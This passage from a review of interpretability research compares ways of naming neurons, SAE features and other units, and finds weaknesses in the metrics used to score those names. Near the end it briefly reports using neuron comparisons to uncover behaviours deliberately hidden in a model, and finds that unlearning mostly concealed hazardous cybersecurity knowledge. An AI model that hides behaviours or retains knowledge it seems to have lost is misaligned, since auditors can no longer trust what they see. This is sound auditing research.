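The features also differed in ways the scores didn't measure. Features from random models tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. In smaller models, the trained version did score higher, which fits Bricken and colleagues' result for a one-layer transformer. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

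Recurrence distinguishes trained models from random ones better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the descriptions could still score highly.

### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. One version fixed the decoder directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder weights. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the decoder directions move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

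Their headline comparison shows small differences between these baselines and ordinary SAEs:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a label from one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The soft-frozen version is a weaker test of randomness than it may seem, because training can still move its directions substantially toward a concept. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any concept direction at right angles to that point. By comparison, two random directions in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

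The stricter versions did worse on several tests. With random decoder directions, the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6, and variance explained fell to 0.58. With random encoder weights, only about 30% of features had descriptions that scored above 0.7. The exception was predicting a label from one feature, where random decoder directions did as well as trained ones in at least one setting. As with neurons, searching through enough features will turn up some matches by chance.

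The soft-frozen result may also help explain seed dependence. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that the decoder directions of ordinary SAEs stay near their random starting points. If two runs start from different random directions, and training moves each toward the same concept until its similarity to the concept is 0.6, the two features will have a similarity of about 0.36 with each other. That is far below the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required, even though both features partly represent the concept.

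### Whether the metrics or the features are at fault

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general, but the SAEs they trained on artificial data also missed most of the true features when some features were much more common than others. The activations were generated from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, and the SAEs had the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and nested SAEs recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. Real features may be easier or harder to recover than these artificial ones.

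The metrics also have faults. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 features. Passages that activated the feature had 1.9 marked tokens on average, and the others had 3.6. A rule that only counted the marks, given how many the non-activating passages had, was right 96.9% of the time, while language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time.

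A score of 84% is weak evidence for a description if a rule that ignores the description can do better. This doesn't show that published rankings of dictionaries are wrong, or that the language models relied on the number of marks. Neither of the two models Chen tested seemed to do so, and removing the clue left one model's scores unchanged. Chen also ran a simulation test on ordinary text, without the clues. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.33 with the right descriptions and 0.01 with shuffled ones, so the descriptions contained information about when the features fire.

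## Tests that put the routes side by side

Researchers can't tell whether a naming method is right about a unit whose function is unknown, so they also test these methods on units they already understand. They hide the known names and count how often the method recovers them.

### Class outputs as an answer key

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, did this with the class outputs of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Their method needs a set of pictures, which don't have to be labelled, and a list of candidate names:

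1. CLIP scores how well each candidate name fits each picture.
2. The classifier runs on the same pictures, and the researchers record the unit's activation on each one.
3. The unit takes the name whose scores best match its activations.

The result depends heavily on how step 3 measures the match. With the 1,000 class names as candidates and ImageNet's validation pictures as input, cosine similarity picked the right name for only 15.9% of the outputs. The best measure picked it for 95%. In simplified form, that measure is

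score of name t = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

B is the set of pictures that activate the unit most strongly, and p(t | B) is the probability, according to CLIP, that they all show t. The second term, p(t), is the same probability averaged over the top pictures of every unit in the layer, so it penalizes names that would fit almost any unit. Suppose λ is 1. If log p(t | B) is −20 and log p(t) is −30 for "bird", its score is 10. If the values for "hummingbird" are −25 and −60, its score is 35. The method therefore picks "hummingbird", even though "bird" fits the pictures better.

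Accuracy also depends on the choice of pictures, and it fell to 70.5% with those from Broden and 46.2% with those from CIFAR-100. Even with CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of dogs or birds, the method found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog outputs and the right species for 22 of 59 bird outputs. It identified two heron outputs from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. The method can apparently name a concept using pictures that only partly resemble it, whereas Network Dissection can't name a concept that its pictures don't contain.

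The 95% also depends on having the right answer in the list. When Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words instead, they used a language model to measure how similar in meaning each chosen word was to the true class name. The average similarity was 0.53, compared with 0.97 when the class names were candidates. Part of that drop was unavoidable, since a list of single words can't include "sea lion". Network Dissection scored 0.30, and MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions of the pictures that activate a unit most, scored 0.28.

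The answer key also has faults. ImageNet's validation pictures for "canoe" all show kayaks, so a method that named this output "kayak" would be marked wrong for describing the pictures correctly. Oikarinen and Weng also chose their measure based on its results on these outputs, which biases the 95% slightly upward.

### From class outputs to hidden neurons

Oikarinen and Weng judged their method's descriptions a good match for 65.5% of 500 random hidden neurons. This figure can't be compared directly with the 95%, which was measured against known answers. But hidden neurons are probably harder to name, because they needn't represent a single concept with a short name.

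The pictures that activate a hidden neuron most may also be a poor guide to its role. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, removed the hidden neurons of ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded how accuracy and loss changed on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. They calculated how much of the total change came from the pictures that activated the neuron most.

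| Pictures included | Share of the neuron's impact |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 | 10.2% |
| Top 5,000 | 31.4% |
| Top 25,000 | 77.5% |

CLIP-Dissect's best measure uses only the top 100 pictures. A picture in the top 100 matters about 7.6 times as much as an average one, but together the 100 account for very little. Pictures further down can also show something different. For example, one neuron in a late layer responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

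Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron with a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, such as

activation ≈ 2 × P(dog) + 1 × P(pet)

where P is the probability that the picture shows the concept. This predicts 3 for a dog and 1 for a cat. On a version of OpenAI's ablation score based on the classifier's loss, the weighted sums scored more than three times as high as the single descriptions from older methods.

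The table probably understates the importance of strong activations. It adds up changes regardless of sign, so thousands of tiny changes can make up a large share of the total. Its results may also not hold for language models. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

### Hidden units compiled from programs

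Some hidden units have known correct labels. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without training. The programmer writes in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention and MLP layers can compute.

For example, a program might calculate what share of the letters so far are "x". Its first operation gives 1 for every "x" and 0 for every other letter. Its second averages those values over all positions up to the current one.

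| Letter | a | x | b | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it "x"? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of "x" so far | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Tracr gives each quantity its own place in the residual stream, so the right name for each is known in advance. On this text, the two highest values of the second quantity both fall on an "x". A method that looked only at top-activating examples might name it "the letter x", and checking that name against the program would show that it is wrong.

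Compiled transformers are much tidier than trained ones. Their variables don't overlap unless a researcher compresses the network, and the networks have no leftover responses from earlier in training. A naming method that fails on compiled transformers is therefore unlikely to work on an ordinary language model, but success on them is weak evidence that it will.

### Testing the scores

Most names can't be checked against a known correct answer, so researchers rely on scores. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 of these scores and used an invented neuron to show what can go wrong. The neuron is shown six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and it fires on the first three, so the correct name is "pet".

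| Name | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The table treats the neuron as the detector. Oikarinen and colleagues swap precision and recall, as Huang and colleagues did. Precision alone can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", which is too broad, and recall alone can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. IoU is highest only for the right name.

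Oikarinen and colleagues used two tests to check whether a score is sound. Both started with a unit and its correct concept. In the missing labels test, they deleted a random half of the concept's labels, which made the concept too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added the label to random inputs until it was twice as common, which made the concept too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units in both tests.

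The researchers ran the tests on class outputs, hidden neurons, concept bottleneck units and linear probes in image and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched their concepts perfectly. The table gives the share of real units for which some of the scores fell.

| Score | Labels removed | Labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Precision alone | 98.7% | 0% |
| Recall alone | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
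| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, half on top-activating inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, random inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Only five scores clearly passed: F1, IoU, correlation on random inputs, cosine similarity, and AUPRC, which summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds. Some of the most widely used scores failed. Showing people a unit's top-activating examples and asking whether the name fits them measures only precision. Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect used versions of this test. Simulation scoring, as OpenAI and Anthropic used it in 2023, measures correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random text. Oikarinen and colleagues think this mixture explains why Huang and colleagues found such low F1 scores among GPT-4's most confident descriptions.

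Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron fires on 0.1% of inputs, and its name matches those inputs exactly. The extra labels test makes the name twice as broad by adding it to about 0.1% of the remaining inputs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on inputs where the neuron fires and on inputs where it doesn't:

balanced accuracy = (1 + 0.999) / 2 = 0.9995

Balanced accuracy has fallen by 0.0005, while IoU has fallen from 1 to 0.5. For a neuron that fires on 10% of inputs, the same change would lower balanced accuracy to 0.944, a drop that is easy to notice.

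Detection tests for sparse autoencoder features have the same weakness, because half of their passages activate the feature. If a feature fires on 0.1% of ordinary passages and its name fits twice as many as it should, the name will wrongly fit only about one in 1,000 of the passages that don't activate it. A test with 100 non-activating passages will usually include none that the name wrongly fits.

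Random extra labels are an artificial kind of error, but using real broader categories instead gave essentially the same results. Passing is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity, for instance, passes but is very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

Oikarinen and colleagues then checked the scores against units with known concepts. They used each score to rate every pairing of a unit with a candidate name, and measured how well it ranked the right pairs above the wrong ones. On this measure, 1 is perfect and chance is close to 0. Correlation did best when calculated on random inputs, at 0.88, but fell to 0.66, near the bottom, on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs. F1 and IoU reached 0.81, and precision alone reached 0.67.

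### Scores earned without reading the description

Even a sound formula can give a misleading score if the test items reveal the answers. In the fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, Chen could identify the passages that activate a feature by counting marked tokens, because the other passages have more marks. In passages that activate the feature, the software marks only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. In the others, it marks as many tokens as are active at all, even weakly, in an average activating passage.

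Two other clues affect simulation scores: a token's position in its excerpt and the order of the excerpts. Neuronpedia cuts its stored examples to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, and in 91.3% of them the peak falls on the ninth token. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest, without using the description or the text, gave an average correlation of 0.73 with the true activations. OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts first. Predicting 1 throughout those excerpts and 0 elsewhere scored 0.227 on 400 neurons, while GPT-4 scored 0.160 using the descriptions.

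GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used this clue. But the comparison shows that a simulator could score 0.160 by distinguishing the top excerpts from the random ones, without any skill at predicting which tokens activate the neuron. Chen therefore recommends reporting how much of a correlation comes from differences within excerpts and how much from differences between them.

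Chen also tested whether scoring models use the clues. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was only about 4 points. If passages with an unmarked middle token were just harder to judge, we would expect a larger drop for Llama too.

These results do not show that the clues change which features score best. For 49 features, one model's scores on the centred snippets correlated more strongly with its scores on ordinary text (rank correlation 0.73) than with the scores of a rule that always picks the middle token (0.51). The ranking therefore reflected the features more than the clue. However, when Chen planted an artificial clue in half of the features, the test missed it in all 200 trials, so it could easily miss a real effect.

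The clue in the fuzzing tests is easy to remove. Chen drew the marks for both kinds of passages from the same distribution, and the counting rule then did no better than chance. Chen suggests publishing every score next to the best result that a rule can get without using the description.

### Features against methods trained on labels

Another way to test a unit's name is to choose the unit by that name and use it for a task. Arora and colleagues note that methods trained on labelled examples often do better at such tasks than sparse autoencoders. They cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2, and a 2025 study of probing by Kantamneni and colleagues.

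AxBench takes its concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope features, so each concept has a feature that is supposed to represent it. A language model writes some texts that contain the concept and some that don't. Each method then scores the texts, and the benchmark reports the AUC. In the steering test, a model rates the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

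overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A method that forces the concept into the text but makes it less fluent gets a low overall score. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 give an overall score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 2) = 1, although their ordinary average is 1.5.

Difference in means was one of the simplest methods for detecting a concept, and one of the best. It subtracts the average activation vector of texts without the concept from the average of texts with it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. Its average AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.70 for the feature whose description supplied the concept. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89, while amplifying the feature scored 0.17.

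The poor detection score seems to be largely due to the names. When the researchers picked a feature using labelled examples instead of the published description, the AUC rose to 0.92. The dictionaries usually contained a feature that tracked the concept, but it often had a different name. Choosing features this way didn't improve steering, though. This isn't surprising, since a feature that detects one concept often promotes another, as Liu, Li and colleagues found with DAFI.

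Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether features make better inputs for a probe than raw activations do. They used 113 classification datasets and chose conditions in which features might help: few training examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Feature-based probes did better on some datasets. But when the researchers used a selection procedure to choose the best probe for each dataset, adding feature-based probes to the options brought no consistent improvement. This is evidence about how useful the features are, not about their names, because a probe can combine many features without using their descriptions.

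Detection doesn't always require labels. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) compares probes on features with two prompt-based methods for monitoring a model's activity. One asks the model directly whether a text meets a description, and the other gives the model the description and then applies a probe to its activations. Asking directly was a reasonable baseline when the amount of computation didn't matter, but probes could do substantially better with enough training data.

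### Neurons chosen by their descriptions

In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap ran similar tests on a model's own neurons. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons for each task, using top-activating passages, automated descriptions and the tokens that the J-lens finds in the output vector. They did not train a dictionary or a probe for the task, or supply labelled examples.

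These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their names evidently carry useful information about when they fire, though labelled examples add more. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

The steering result looks much better than AxBench's result for features, but the two studies used different tests, so the comparison doesn't show that neurons steer better than features. One possible reason is that Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the output before choosing it. A description based only on what activates a neuron can miss this, as with their "John" neuron.

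Shone and Dunlap also compared individual neurons before and after further training. Because the original and retrained models have the same neurons, a researcher can see which ones changed. This helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. In another case, Shone and Dunlap studied models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. These results support using neurons to investigate a model, but they don't measure how many neuron names are right.

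### Circuits of neurons and of features

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with features on the fourth claim a name can imply, that the network relies on the unit. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, which are small sets of units that carry out a particular task. The task was to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". Some sentences had a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like does".

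To rank the units, they compared pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. A unit's importance is roughly

(activation on one sentence − activation on the other) × slope

where the slope is how fast the model's preference for the right verb changes with the unit's activation. If a neuron's activation is 0.9 on "The parents" and 0.1 on "The parent", and the slope is 0.5, its importance is 0.4.

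They then kept the most important units, set all the others to their average activations, and measured

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − baseline) / (normal preference − baseline)

The baseline is the preference when every unit is set to its average. If the preference is normally 4, 0 at baseline, and 3.6 with the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's units to their averages. If the circuit includes everything that matters, the same formula should then give a value close to zero.

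| What the circuit consists of | Result |
|---|---|
| Entries of the MLP layers' output | About 100 times as many units as with neurons |
| Neurons, older estimate of importance | Somewhat more units than with features |
| Neurons, newer estimate of importance | Near-perfect scores with about 200 neurons |

Earlier comparisons concluded that features gave much smaller circuits than neurons, but they counted the entries of an MLP layer's output as neurons. These entries, like the final-layer numbers in BERT, aren't true neurons. The older method of estimating a unit's effect averages the slope over ten points between the two activations. The newer method, RelP, needs a single backward pass through a simplified version of the model with its nonlinear parts held fixed. With RelP, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of features trained on the MLP outputs. Results for two Gemma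 2 models were similar.

Another advantage of neurons is that a circuit of them has no reconstruction error, which a circuit of features may have to include as an extra, unnamed unit.

The 200 neurons are a tiny share of the model's 458,752, even though the count treats the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units. But subject-verb agreement is a simple task, and the sentences follow fixed templates. The method also selects units without using their names, so a circuit could work perfectly even if every name were wrong. Arora and colleagues came closer to testing names on questions that require finding a city's state and then that state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as finding the state, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

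### The four routes compared

Researchers have directly compared inspected neurons with SAE features on effect and use, at least in some models, but other direct comparisons are rare. In the table, an asterisk marks a claim about one route for which there seems to be no direct comparison with another listed route.

| | Class output | Concept bottleneck unit | Inspected neuron | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
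| Recall | High on ordinary test pictures, lower on unusual ones * | High on the bird labels * | Often misses weaker or less typical cases * | Rarely measured, and absorption creates gaps * |
| Precision | Lowered by shortcuts * | High on the bird labels, though the unit may be using the wrong evidence * | Often high only for strong activations * | Often high only for strong activations * |
| Effect | Guaranteed by the design * | Usually as named, but corrections can backfire * | Partly readable from the output vector | Often a related concept instead of the named one |
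| Use | Guaranteed by the design * | Depends on whether information can bypass the unit * | Small groups matter, single neurons often don't | Small groups matter, along with the reconstruction error |
| Labels needed | One class per training picture | Every concept for every training picture, or a model's substitutes | None for training, some for testing the name | None for training, some for testing the name |
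| Typical failure | Responds to something that accompanies the object | Leakage | Name describes only part of what the neuron does | Name doesn't fit, or the feature misses cases it should cover |
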